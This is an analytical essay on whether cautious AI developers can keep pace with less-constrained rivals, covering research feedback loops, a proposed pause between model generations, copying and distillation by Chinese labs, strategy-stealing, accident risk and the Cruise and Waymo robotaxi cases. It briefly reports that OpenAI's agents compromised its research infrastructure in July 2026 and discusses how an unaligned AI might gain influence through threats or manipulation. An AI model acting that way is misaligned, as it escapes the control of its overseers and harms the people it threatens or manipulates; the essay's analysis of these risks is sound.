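A doubling in speed could be the start of runaway growth or a step up to a new steady pace. Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining if it would continue without more researchers, chips or other outside inputs. Whether it continues depends on how strongly each improvement helps produce the next.

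The estimate starts from algorithmic efficiency, which is how little computing it takes to train a model to a given level. Efficiency and the research effort behind it have both roughly tripled each year, so each further tripling of efficiency takes about three times as much effort. Tripling efficiency also raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, by about seven points. The loop sustains itself only if those seven points make research three times as productive, a gain of about 15% per point. If the gain is smaller, progress slows unless the developer keeps adding people and computing.

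Cunningham and colleagues compare this threshold with a rough estimate for Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than a model from February 2025, when AI gave engineers close to zero benefit. Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold gain, or 9% per point, which is very likely too high. At 9%, the loop has about 60% of the strength it needs to reach the threshold.

Cotra's larger estimate doesn't clearly change the answer. If labour counts for half of research, a tenfold gain in labour raises total research effort only 3.2-fold. Spread over at least 16 points, that is at most about 7.5% per point. But the answer depends on the gain from the next point, and an average over so many months could hide a steep recent rise. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been increasing. In a note for METR (2026), two of them wrote that they can't rule out a long and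 rapid acceleration.

Reinvestment can make up some of the shortfall. Developers can spend the revenue from better models on chips and data for still better ones. In the paper's fuller model, the strength of this loop adds to that of the research loop. If the research loop has 60% of the strength it needs, reinvestment has to supply only the other 40%, though it works more slowly because a developer has to buy and install the chips. A cautious developer that loses customers has less to reinvest, and if it also restricts the use of AI in its own research, it weakens both loops.

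Several bottlenecks could stop the process:

- **Computing for experiments.** In 2024, OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing on experiments and only 10% on final training runs. Researchers who have ideas ten times as fast still have to wait for chips to test them.
- **Human judgement.** If AI can't choose promising research directions, the people who do so will eventually set the pace.
- **Work that AI can't improve.** Suppose two steps in training a model each use half of the computing. If AI makes one step ten times as efficient, the total falls by 45%. However good AI gets at that step, the total can never fall by more than half.
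- **Data.** Developers may run short of good examples for training, though AI systems might help to produce them.
- **Power, money and politics.** Developers cancelled at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition.

AI could also become very good at improving algorithms without getting much better at the work most customers pay for. A developer could then pull far ahead on research benchmarks while its share of revenue barely changed.

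### The price of waiting between generations

In November 2026, Amodei proposed legislation that would make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. If every developer waited, their shares would change little, though whether rivals would agree to wait is a question of strategy. A developer that waited alone would grow more slowly.

If all work on the next generation stopped during the wait, the growth rate would fall by a fraction d/(T + d).

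| Time to build a generation | 60-day wait | 75-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve months | 14% | 17% | 20% |
| Six months | 25% | 29% | 33% |
| Two months | 50% | 55% | 60% |

The proposed wait would delay research by less than this, because researchers could keep working with the previous model. The delay depends on how much the new model would have sped them up. If the new model scores five points higher on the Epoch index, and each point makes research 9% faster, research goes 1.54 times as fast with it. Without it, research goes at 65% of that speed, so a 75-day wait loses the equivalent of 26 days. At the 15% threshold, the new model doubles the speed of research, and the same wait loses about 37 days.

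The next table shows how this would affect a developer that waits 75 days after every generation and starts level with a rival that never waits. Both double in size with each generation.

| Speed of work during the wait | Growth rate lost, six-month cycle | Share after two years | Growth rate lost, two-month cycle | Share after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 13% | 41% | 30% | 8% |
| 50% | 17% | 38% | 38% | 4% |
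| None | 29% | 31% | 55% | 1% |

After two years, the cautious developer is still a serious competitor on a six-month cycle, even if all work stops during the wait, but is marginal on a two-month cycle, even if most of the work continues. No developer is known to produce a much stronger generation every two months, and doubling in size that often would mean growing 64-fold a year. But the wait was designed for a time when AI does much of the research, and cycles may get that short then.

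On 20 July 2026, OpenAI shut down a system used for training after discovering that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It then restored the system with much tighter controls. OpenAI measured a sharp fall in the computing used for reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error. It also paused this training for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release.

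In August, OpenAI placed further restrictions on its Astra model because of its possible hacking abilities. Over the next week, the computing used for Astra-class models in these workloads fell by another 59%, but researchers made up for about 85% of the drop by running other models on the free chips. Delaying one model therefore leaves few chips idle. It may still slow research by more than the remaining 15% of the drop suggests, because OpenAI measured how busy the chips were, not the value of the research, and researchers had presumably chosen Astra because they thought that work was more valuable.

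A modest delay can go with a large loss of share, as in Davidson's model. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day wait after every model delays superintelligence by 126 days in total. If the leader is doubling every two months by then, a developer 126 days behind is about a quarter of its size, which is consistent with the low shares in the table.

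## Copying, and what cannot be copied

The growth models described so far leave out copying. A developer that falls behind can read the leader's papers, hire its researchers and train on its products' answers. This can stop a faster-growing leader's size advantage from widening forever.

### Catching up with a faster rival

In 1966, the economists Richard Nelson and Edmund Phelps proposed a simple rule for how technology spreads: the further a country is behind the best available technology, the faster it improves by adopting it. We can add this rule to the two-actor model. Let x be the natural logarithm of the leader's size divided by the cautious follower's. The growth gap Δ adds to x every year, and copying subtracts the catch-up rate c (the proportion of its remaining gap that the follower closes each year) times x:

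dx/dt = Δ − cx

While the follower is close behind, it has little to copy, so the gap x grows. Once x reaches Δ/c, copying adds as much to the follower's growth as caution takes away, and x stays there.

Suppose the growth gap is 0.2 a year and the catch-up rate is 0.5. At that rate, a follower would close half of a fixed gap in about 17 months. With these values, x settles at 0.4, which leaves the follower at e^(−0.4), or 67%, of the leader's size.

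| Years from an equal start | Follower's size without copying | With copying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% of the leader's | 85% |
| 3 | 55% | 73% |
| 5 | 37% | 69% |
| 10 | 14% | 67% |
| 20 | 2% | 67% |

If a cautious actor can copy a faster-growing rival, its lag levels off instead of compounding, and the growth gap it can tolerate no longer depends on how long the contest lasts. Without copying, an actor that starts level with its rival and wants to keep a quarter of the total for ten years can tolerate a growth gap of 11 percentage points a year. With a catch-up rate (c) of 0.5, it can tolerate a gap (Δ) of 55 points a year indefinitely, because it keeps its quarter as long as Δ/c stays below 1.1.

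The model works best for things that are mostly knowledge, such as how to train a good AI model. A firm that learns its rival's training method still has to buy the chips, and it doesn't get the rival's customers or cash. If growth accelerates, the gap between the actors' growth rates may keep widening, and then x keeps rising unless copying speeds up too.

### How far followers trail the AI frontier

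The best-measured followers in AI are Chinese developers and the makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download. The two groups overlap heavily. In October 2025, Epoch AI measured the best open-weight models as an average of three months behind the best closed ones on the Epoch index. By May 2026, it put the lag at four months, or 8 points. Tripling training efficiency adds about 7 points, so an 8-point gap equals roughly a 3.5-fold difference in efficiency.

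Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind.

Open-weight models show a similar lag in hacking ability. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months.

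*How far behind are open models* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Public benchmarks probably understate the lag, because developers can train towards them.

Models with similar average scores can also differ greatly on the hardest tasks. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the American think tank SCSP, puts the Chinese model Kimi K3 only 5 points below Claude Fable 5 on the Epoch index. But UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a larger gap on 41 tasks based on real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. The best American models gained full control of the target in 20 of these tasks on average, while Kimi K3 did so in none.

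These lags could grow to as much as nine months as chip rules and a crackdown on copying take effect, according to *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026). *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing.

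### From a lag to a catch-up rate

A steady lag doesn't prove that anyone is copying. A developer that started seven months late and progressed as fast as the leader would stay seven months behind even if it copied nothing. To estimate the catch-up rate, we also need to know how fast the follower would progress without copying.

Suppose its own work would give it a fraction f of the leader's growth rate g. If the lag is steady, copying must supply the rest, which is (1 − f)g. A lag of L years makes x equal to gL, so

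c = (1 − f) / L

The table gives the catch-up rate per year for three lags.

| Lag | No progress alone | Half the leader's pace alone | Three quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 3.0 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 7 months | 1.7 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| 10 months | 1.2 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

Nobody has measured f, but it is well above zero, because Chinese developers publish their own inventions and run many experiments. A catch-up rate of about 1 per year is a reasonable guess, though anything from 0.3 to 2 would fit the evidence.

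The history of the gap gives a rough check. By SCSP's reading of Epoch's chart, the difference between the best American and Chinese models fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, when DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1. If Chinese developers' own work had only kept pace with American work, closing the gap that fast would have required a catch-up rate of 1.6 a year. But they were also building up from a small base, so some of the gain probably came from their own work. By November 2025 the gap had widened to about 9 points. A constant growth gap and catch-up rate can't produce both the narrowing and the widening, so at least one of them must have changed.

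If copying happens at a catch-up rate of 1, a developer that waits 75 days after every generation and works at 65% of full speed in the meantime would see its share settle at about 46% on a six-month cycle and 22% on a two-month cycle. Without copying, its share falls to 41% and 8% within two years. The figures with copying are optimistic because they assume that everything that makes a developer big can be copied.

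### How knowledge leaks

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines how developers with little computing power might keep up with those with much more. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

Rivals can easily get ideas from published results. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, several developers followed within months. Just knowing that an idea works can help rivals, because it persuades them to put effort into it. But a developer that understood a new method on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months for a training run, and the leader would keep improving in the meantime.

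Researchers also take knowledge with them when they change jobs. This helps the leaders too, since they can pay more. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living.

Training on a rival's outputs, often called distillation, probably helps followers most. When DeepSeek trained smaller models on R1's answers, one with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on a mathematics competition, compared with 79.8% for R1, while one with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9%. About 4 billion tokens of R1's output are enough for this kind of training, and Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation makes a tenfold disadvantage in computing power several times smaller but doesn't remove it.

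According to SCSP, Anthropic says four Chinese companies used about 49,000 fraudulent accounts to make at least 44.8 million exchanges with Claude. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents found increasingly sophisticated ways of training on American models' outputs (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026). It is less clear how much the companies gained. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that US agencies accused six Chinese companies of the practice, but that analysts don't consider it the only explanation for their progress. SCSP also warns that benchmark scores can't be used to separate the effects of copying from those of Chinese developers' own engineering.

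A cautious follower might copy more slowly than these companies because it may refuse to open fraudulent accounts or break a rival's terms of use. If it also tests what it copies before release, its customers get each new idea later.

### When the cautious actor is ahead

Copying also helps a less-constrained follower catch up with a cautious leader, which has already paid for the discoveries. The follower may leave out the safeguards. In the government tests, Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits or attack a simulated company network. AISI therefore treats the lag as time for defenders to prepare before others can use the same capabilities without the same safeguards.

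Advocates of slowing American AI development need to know whether Chinese developers would overtake American ones. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, argue that the answer depends on how much of Chinese capability is homegrown and how much comes from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and other routes. They argue that the present lag doesn't answer the question.

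Suppose a follower has stayed a steady seven months behind the leader, and the leader then stops completely. In the catch-up model, a follower that depends on copying slows down as it approaches the leader, while one that makes its own discoveries doesn't. If the leader only slows down, it stays ahead as long as it still moves faster than the follower could alone.

| Follower's pace alone, as a share of the leader's | Time to draw level if the leader stops | Largest lasting slowdown that keeps the leader ahead |
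|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7 months | None |
| 75% | 8 months | Just under 25% |
| 50% | 10 months | Just under 50% |
| 25% | 13 months | Just under 75% |
| 0% | Never | Anything short of a stop |

Staying ahead may not be enough for a cautious leader, because its lead can still shrink. If the follower can manage half the leader's original pace without copying, and the leader slows by 30%, the lead eventually shrinks from seven months to four. Stopping distillation would help a cautious leader by reducing the catch-up rate, and tilmanr and Schaeffer single out distillation because it seems important and fixable.

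### Whether copying would survive advanced AI

In a Forethought essay, Tom Davidson considers copying the best objection to his argument that one country could outgrow the rest of the world. In the twentieth century, Japan and China grew much faster than the United States by adopting technology that already existed. Davidson gives three reasons to expect countries that are behind in artificial general intelligence to catch up the same way. Companies that sell access to their AI let others train on its answers, buyers can take apart any chip or robot they obtain, and spies and hackers are hard to stop.

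Davidson also gives an economic reason why copying would be hard to block. If American companies build the best AI, they will have abundant mental labour, but most of the world's factories, raw materials and manual workers will be elsewhere. The companies will compete to sell their AI to manufacturers in other countries. German manufacturers, for example, will use its instructions to build robots in German factories, and those robots will build the next generation there too. The American government could ban such sales, but at the cost of a great deal of revenue, and Chinese companies might take the customers. Davidson concludes that a leader could block copying only with a large, coordinated effort, though he is less certain about this than about any other part of his argument.

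Automated laboratories might keep secrets better than today's do. An AI researcher doesn't move to a competitor or talk to friends who work there, and a company that needs few human researchers can tell fewer people how its models work. Such a company might also earn more by using its best model for its own research than by selling it. Epoch AI points out that withholding the strongest models would make distillation much harder. If a developer kept each model private for six months, rivals that learn only from released products would fall about six months further behind.

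Secrecy would have weak points, though. A thief who copies the weights of an automated researcher gets all the model's skills at once, while hiring a human researcher brings only what that person knows. Withholding models also costs revenue, and a company with close competitors may not be able to afford it for long. Secrecy could therefore sharply lower the catch-up rate for most followers but leave it very high for one with good hackers.

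### Copying a strategy instead of a product

A follower that copies discoveries has to wait for the leader to make them, so it might do better to copy the leader's strategy instead. *The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) asks whether people could always do this against AI systems that don't share their values.

The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain influence over the long-run future, an equally large group of people has a comparable one that would gain them about as much flexible influence. Flexible influence is influence they can decide how to use later. If this holds and unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources, the people with the other 99% could divide into 99 groups, each with 1%, and each group could do as well as the AI. They should then expect to keep 99% of the influence.

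The term "strategy stealing" comes from game theory, and the strategy can be copied without spying on the opponent. A paperclip maximiser, a stock example of an AI with a pointless goal, might start companies and invest the profits. An aligned AI could use the same planning methods to do the same for its owners.

For a cautious actor, this would mean that good intentions are no handicap in themselves. But Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption can fail. He considers alignment the most important: if people can build powerful AI but can't point it at their own goals, they can't use the strategy of building it. Several of the others would also hurt cautious actors:

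- **Fragility.** An AI that doesn't need living people can threaten to release an engineered plague. People can't make the same threat, because they would also die from it.
- **Persuasion.** Simple ideologies may be easier to spread than subtle values, and a rival may be able to manipulate the people whose wishes an aligned AI follows.
- **Bargaining.** A group with 1% of the resources could threaten to destroy the world unless it gets half. The majority has no use for that threat.
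- **Recklessness.** An actor that doesn't mind a risk of destroying the world can use productive but dangerous methods.
- **Other things to spend on.** If people put only a tenth of their resources into influencing the future, and the AI puts in everything, its 1% of the resources could bring it nearly 10% of the influence.

Christiano thinks recklessness probably matters little to the long-term outcome, because it seems much easier to cause extinction deliberately than by accident. He concludes that the strategy-stealing assumption isn't really true but is close enough to the truth to use in planning. He adds that a majority doesn't have to match a dangerous minority's strategy if it can stop the minority.

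Wei Dai, a researcher who commented at length on the essay, doubts that people could make use of the best strategies even with aligned AI. If the AI acts only on plans and preferences that its users endorse, their mistakes limit what it can do, and people commonly fail to understand complicated strategies. Dai compares this to playing chess against a superhuman AI. You may know that your opponent is getting into better positions, but you can't stop it unless you let your own AI choose all your moves.

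Christiano replies that users don't need to understand every move. They can ask for something broad, such as making money while keeping the users in control of it, and leave the AI to work out how. Dai objects that this instruction is much looser than the ones Christiano's earlier proposals relied on for safety. Human review raises a similar problem. A company can keep pace if it stops requiring staff to understand each decision, but it then gives up the precaution that made it different from less cautious competitors.

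Dai also thinks that matching an opponent's influence may not be enough. Even a one-time advantage for actors who care more about the distant future could deprive everyone else of much of what the universe has to offer.

### Burning resources for speed

Some strategies work only for actors who don't care what they destroy. Joe Carlsmith's talk *Can goodness compete?* (2025) illustrates this with agents he calls locusts, which want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. On reaching a new galaxy, a locust might burn nearly all of it to reach the next one 1% faster. Someone who wanted the galaxy for happy lives, or even for paperclips, would lose far more than they gained by doing the same.

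A 1% advantage in speed can decide a race when whoever arrives first keeps everything. A locust that leaves a year after its rival but travels 1% faster catches up after about a century, and from then on reaches every galaxy along that route first. A century is a tiny part of a journey between galaxies, so a small head start would not protect the rival.

Carlsmith distinguishes this problem from an arms race, in which both sides would rather spend less on weapons and a trustworthy agreement can help them both. He considers this problem harder to solve because a locust wants to burn and so has no reason to agree to burn less.

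Carlsmith admits he chose locusts because they are a difficult case, and he doesn't claim that anyone like them exists today. But he thinks competition may favour actors who come to value power for its own sake, and lists less exotic advantages of the same kind. An actor willing to lie or steal has options that an honest one doesn't, and an actor that never considers whether its plan causes suffering saves time. An honest actor can copy the results of such behaviour, but would have to give up its honesty to copy the behaviour itself.

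The obvious remedy is to prevent anyone from creating locusts, or to stop the locusts before they become powerful. Carlsmith thinks the best futures probably require some control of this kind, but he finds it frightening. A government strong enough to enforce such control everywhere could become a tyranny or stop all further progress.

Control would matter less if defence were much easier than attack, because locusts might then outpace their neighbours but be unable to take anything from them. One commenter on the talk thinks there is about an 80% chance that defence has this advantage in space, and estimates that letting locusts compete freely would lose about 20% of the future's value on average. Together, these figures imply that locusts take everything when defence fails and almost nothing when it holds. Carlsmith says he isn't an expert on the physics and is surprised by how confident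 other people are.

Strong defences protect only what an actor already holds, so they wouldn't stop a locust from taking galaxies it reaches first. The same commenter lists a race to launch space probes as a separate danger, because it could disadvantage actors who want more time to reflect.

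## Accidents and the growth rate of risk-takers

The discussion so far has left out the losses a less-constrained actor can suffer from skipping tests. Some of those tests would have prevented accidents, and one bad accident can cost a firm more than it gained from several years of faster growth. A cautious firm can therefore outgrow a less cautious one if accidents are frequent and severe enough and most of the damage falls on the firm that caused them.

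### Why long-run growth depends on logarithms

A firm that grows by 50% one year and shrinks by 50% the next ends at 75% of its original size, because 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. Growth multiplies, so we find the average growth rate by averaging the logarithms of the growth factors. Averaging the percentages would give zero and miss the loss. The logarithms are 0.405 and −0.693, and their average is −0.144, a loss of about 13% a year.

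We can now add accidents to the two-actor model. The less-constrained actor still grows faster by Δ, but it has λ accidents a year on average, and each one leaves it with a fraction r of its size. In the long run, the cautious actor gains share if

λ × ln(1/r) > Δ

Suppose the less-constrained firm's annual growth rate is 10 percentage points higher than its cautious rival's, but each accident halves its size. The natural logarithm of 2 is 0.693, so the break-even frequency is 0.10/0.693, or about 0.14 accidents a year (one every seven years). If accidents are more frequent than that, the firm loses ground in the long run, even though it grows faster than its rival in every year without one. If the cautious firm also has accidents that halve its size, λ is the difference between the two firms' accident frequencies.

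The table shows how often accidents must happen to cancel out different growth gaps.

| Size lost in each accident | Gap of 2 points a year | Gap of 10 points | Gap of 50 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Every 5 years | Every 13 months | Every 11 weeks |
| 50% | Every 35 years | Every 7 years | Every 17 months |
| 90% | Every 115 years | Every 23 years | Every 5 years |
| 99% | Every 230 years | Every 46 years | Every 9 years |

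In a fast-growing industry, risk-takers can grow much faster than cautious firms, so cautious firms would come out ahead only if accidents were frequent or nearly destroyed the firms that had them. But fast growth also means that interruptions set a firm back further. If a firm that would have doubled in a year shuts down for that year, it ends up half the size it would have been.

Most accidents at AI developers have done them far less damage than that. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in July 2026 after its agents compromised its research infrastructure. Even if such a pause stopped all growth at a firm that doubles in size every year, the firm would end up less than 3% smaller than it would have been without the pause. It would take nearly four such pauses a year to cancel a 10-point advantage.

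The formula describes long-run growth, and ten years may be too short for the long-run result to appear. At the break-even frequency of 14% a year, the less-constrained firm has a 24% chance of getting through ten years without an accident, which would leave it 2.7 times the size of its cautious rival. It has a 34% chance of exactly one accident, which would still leave it 1.4 times the rival's size. It therefore has a 58% chance of being ahead after ten years.

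The risk-taking firm's average size across all cases is 32% larger than the cautious firm's, because a few lucky outcomes raise the average. An investor with small stakes in many such firms cares about that average, and would prefer them to cautious firms unless the accident rate exceeded 20% a year. A firm's employees have more reason to care about the typical outcome. Diversified investors may therefore push firms to take more risk than is good for the firms' survival.

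### The Kelly criterion

Gamblers face the same problem when they decide how much to stake. Suppose a gambler wins 60% of bets at even odds and always stakes the same fraction of their money.

| Fraction staked | Average gain per bet | Typical result after 100 bets |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 4.5 times the starting money |
| 20% | 4% | 7.5 times |
| 40% | 8% | 0.8 times |
| 100% | 20% | Nothing |

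Raising the stake always raises the average gain per bet, but beyond 20% it lowers long-run growth. The rule of staking the fraction that maximises the average logarithm of wealth is called the Kelly criterion, after a 1956 paper by John Kelly. At even odds, this fraction is the chance of winning minus the chance of losing, which here is 60% − 40% = 20%. *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008) adds, citing later work by Leo Breiman, that this rule also gives the best chance of long-run survival.

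The table shows that too much caution slows growth, as does recklessness. The gambler who stakes 10% never comes close to ruin but falls steadily behind the one who stakes 20%. Likewise, a cautious AI developer can expect to overtake a rival only if the rival takes more risk than is best for its own growth. A bolder rival that stays within that limit keeps gaining share.

### Which investors end up with the wealth

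Kelly's gambler faces fixed odds, but in a market the odds depend on prices, which change as investors gain and lose money. Blume and Easley showed in 1992 that wealth in a market still shifts toward the investor whose share of the total has the highest expected logarithmic growth rate. The best possible rule is to save at least as large a fraction of one's wealth as anyone else does, and to divide the savings according to the true probability of each outcome. If only one investor follows this rule, that investor eventually owns everything.

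Suppose two investors save the same fraction of their wealth and bet each year on whether an accident will happen. The true chance is 10%. One investor knows this and puts 10% of the money on an accident. The other believes the chance is 2% and puts 2% on it. In a year without an accident, the optimist gains about 9% relative to the accurate investor. In a year with one, the optimist's relative wealth falls by 80%. After 30 years, the optimist typically has about 8% as much money as the accurate investor. But there is a 35% chance of no accident in the first ten years, which would leave the optimist 2.3 times as rich as the accurate investor and easily mistaken for the better one.

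In Blume and Easley's later model, from *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (2006), investors also choose how much to save. Their survival then depends only on their patience and the accuracy of their beliefs, not on their willingness to take risks. Someone who underestimates the chance of an accident will charge too little for a promise to pay out if one happens. People who know the true odds buy these promises and collect often enough to end up with the wealth. This market therefore eliminates people who misjudge risks, but people who take risks knowingly can survive.

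The result requires complete markets, in which people can trade claims on every possible event. Without them, an investor with false beliefs can outgrow an accurate one. In an example by Blume and Easley, two people buy an asset that doubles their money each period. One knows this, but the other believes it will triple and therefore saves more. The accurate investor can't profit from the optimist's mistake because no available trade pays off when the optimist is wrong. The accurate investor's share of their combined wealth falls from half to under 2% in ten periods.

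Two other conditions are that investors are equally patient and that the economy's total resources stay within fixed limits. A more patient investor saves more, which can make up for worse forecasts. If total resources keep growing fast enough, people who care less about keeping their consumption even over time can take over despite less accurate beliefs.

Competition between AI developers doesn't meet these conditions. The industry is growing very fast, and a cautious developer can't easily buy a claim that pays out if a rival's model causes a disaster. A developer that underestimates its risks might therefore raise more money, build more data centres and stay ahead for a long time, much like the optimist who saved more.

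### When many firms take the risk

Even if recklessness ruins the typical firm, it may not ruin all of them. Suppose 20 reckless firms each have a 10% chance of ruin every year. About seven of them remain after ten years:

20 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 7

If each survivor has grown 10 points a year faster than a cautious firm that started at the same size, it is now 2.7 times as large. The seven survivors would then hold about 49% of a market shared with 20 such cautious firms, none of which had accidents. With a 30-point advantage, they would hold 88%. In both cases the biggest firms are all reckless, so anyone who looked only at them would conclude that recklessness works.

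The economists Bradford DeLong, Andrei Shleifer and colleagues made a similar argument about investors in 1991. They thought investors who underestimate their risks could survive as a group and even gain wealth, because a few get lucky although they usually do badly. Blume and Easley reply that this is true only if there are infinitely many investors. With any finite number, every investor in the group eventually falls behind, so the group does too.

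With the 10-point advantage, the 20 reckless firms' average combined size after 30 years is 85% of the cautious firms' combined size. But there is a 42% chance that none of the reckless firms are left by then, and that chance keeps rising. If new reckless firms replaced the ruined ones, the group might never disappear. The example also assumes that accidents are independent. If all 20 firms had copied the same flawed method, one discovery could ruin them together.

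### Harm that falls on everyone

The break-even formula treats accidents as a private risk, which means that the damage falls only on the firm that took it. An accident might also hurt the cautious firm, for example by frightening customers away from all AI products. If the accident leaves the reckless firm with a fraction r of its size and the cautious one with a fraction c, the cautious firm gains share only if

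λ × ln(c/r) > Δ

Suppose the reckless firm keeps half of its size after an accident and the cautious firm keeps 70%. With the same 10-point gap, the break-even accident frequency rises from 14% to 30% a year. If both keep half, the logarithm is zero and accidents give the cautious firm no advantage, however often they happen. A disaster that kills everyone is the extreme case of a shared risk, and some game models of AI races assume such a disaster. If the cautious firm is hit harder, perhaps because it has smaller reserves, accidents help the reckless one.

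Over many years, therefore, firms that risk their own assets tend to drop out of the competition, while firms that push risk onto others keep growing. Suppose one developer saves money by not backing up its data, and another saves the same amount by not screening requests for help with cyberattacks. The first will eventually lose valuable work, but the second may lose nothing, because the victims of its customers' attacks bear the damage. Caution about risks to others gives a firm a relative advantage only if someone penalizes careless rivals, for example through lawsuits, fines or the loss of a licence.

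### Cruise and Waymo

Robotaxis offer a real case in which a regulator penalized a company. California had allowed Cruise, which was mostly owned by General Motors, to carry paying passengers in San Francisco with nobody at the wheel. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reports that as Cruise expanded, city officials objected that its cars blocked traffic and got in the way of emergency crews. A week after the company's latest approval, one of its cars collided with a fire truck, injuring a passenger. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles then asked Cruise to scale back its operations.

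On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which ran her over and stopped. The car's software misclassified the collision as a side impact. About a twentieth of a second later, the car began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise did not volunteer to regulators that its car had dragged a pedestrian. On 24 October 2023, the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that its vehicles were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information (*DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023). Cruise stopped its public robotaxi service, dismissed many of its leaders and cut 24% of its workforce. In December 2024, GM stopped funding the robotaxi business.

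At least one precaution would have cost Cruise almost nothing. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) suggests that after hitting a pedestrian, the car could have waited for a remote worker to confirm that it should move again. According to Koopman, remote staff had connected to the car within five seconds, so this rule would have delayed a few cars very briefly after serious crashes. The other suggested precaution, a safety driver in every car, would have been much more expensive.

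Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, was slower in some respects. It has run robotaxis in a few cities since 2020, according to Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026). It did not offer passengers freeway trips in California until November 2025, after years of driving on freeways without passengers.

While Cruise was suspended, Waymo kept growing. The Washington Times (2024) reports that Waymo's total driverless miles were just over 7 million in late 2023 and had more than tripled by September 2024. By June 2026, the total had reached 271 million, according to Waymo. A company that had matched Waymo in late 2023 and then added no more miles would have had less than a third of Waymo's total within a year, and under 3% by June 2026. To close the first year's gap alone, it would have had to grow 10 percentage points a year faster than Waymo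 for about eleven years.

Most of the damage to Cruise came from losing its permits. The direct federal penalty was tiny by comparison, at $500,000, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, an announcement by the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California. The accident injured the pedestrian, and Cruise's own loss was large relative to its ambitions only because the state could take its cars off the road. An AI developer whose products hurt strangers may face no regulator with comparable power.

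It is less clear that the crash caused the company's closure. Lawyers hired by Cruise blamed the suspension on how managers dealt with regulators, calling it "a proverbial self-inflicted wound". An honest report might have led to a milder penalty. GM (2024) attributed its exit to the time and money needed to expand and to increasing competition. Cruise had lost more than $10 billion since 2016 on less than $500 million in revenue, according to Silicon UK's *GM Kills Cruise Robotaxi Business, After Funding Is Pulled*. GM might have given up anyway, though the lost year probably worsened both of the problems it cited.

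We also can't use the Cruise case to estimate how often a company like it would have a ruinous accident. With only one event, the true frequency could plausibly be anywhere from about a fortieth of the observed one to more than five times as high. We can't compare the two companies' ordinary crash rates either. Carrier Management (2026) reports that researchers counted 89 crashes involving Waymo and 50 involving Cruise that were serious enough to report to the police, but had mileage figures only for Waymo. The Cruise case does show that one badly handled accident can undo years of expansion, so the faster mover doesn't always win.

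Some of the harm could also have spread to Waymo. On the day of the suspension, San Francisco's city attorney repeated a request that the state reverse its approval of unlimited expansion for driverless cars in general (*City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles*, 2023). Waymo's later growth suggests any damage to it was small or temporary, so the risk fell mostly on Cruise.

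Waymo now provides more than half a million rides a week. By its own analysis, its cars were in 82% fewer crashes that caused injuries than human drivers would have been over the same distance (0.67 per million miles compared with 3.77). *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, describes an independent study that found 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police. Neither comparison covers freeways. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that robotaxis often drive empty, which lowers the number of people a crash can injure.

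Waymo has had the most trouble with regulators over freeway driving. Sataua (2026) reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that three of its cars entered a construction closure near Burlingame, California, on 5 November 2026. Another tried to get around police cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions, but on 11 November the DMV barred its driverless cars from freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety". A similar restriction in May had led to corrections, but they did not solve the problem. The new restriction will stay in place until Waymo shows regulators that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

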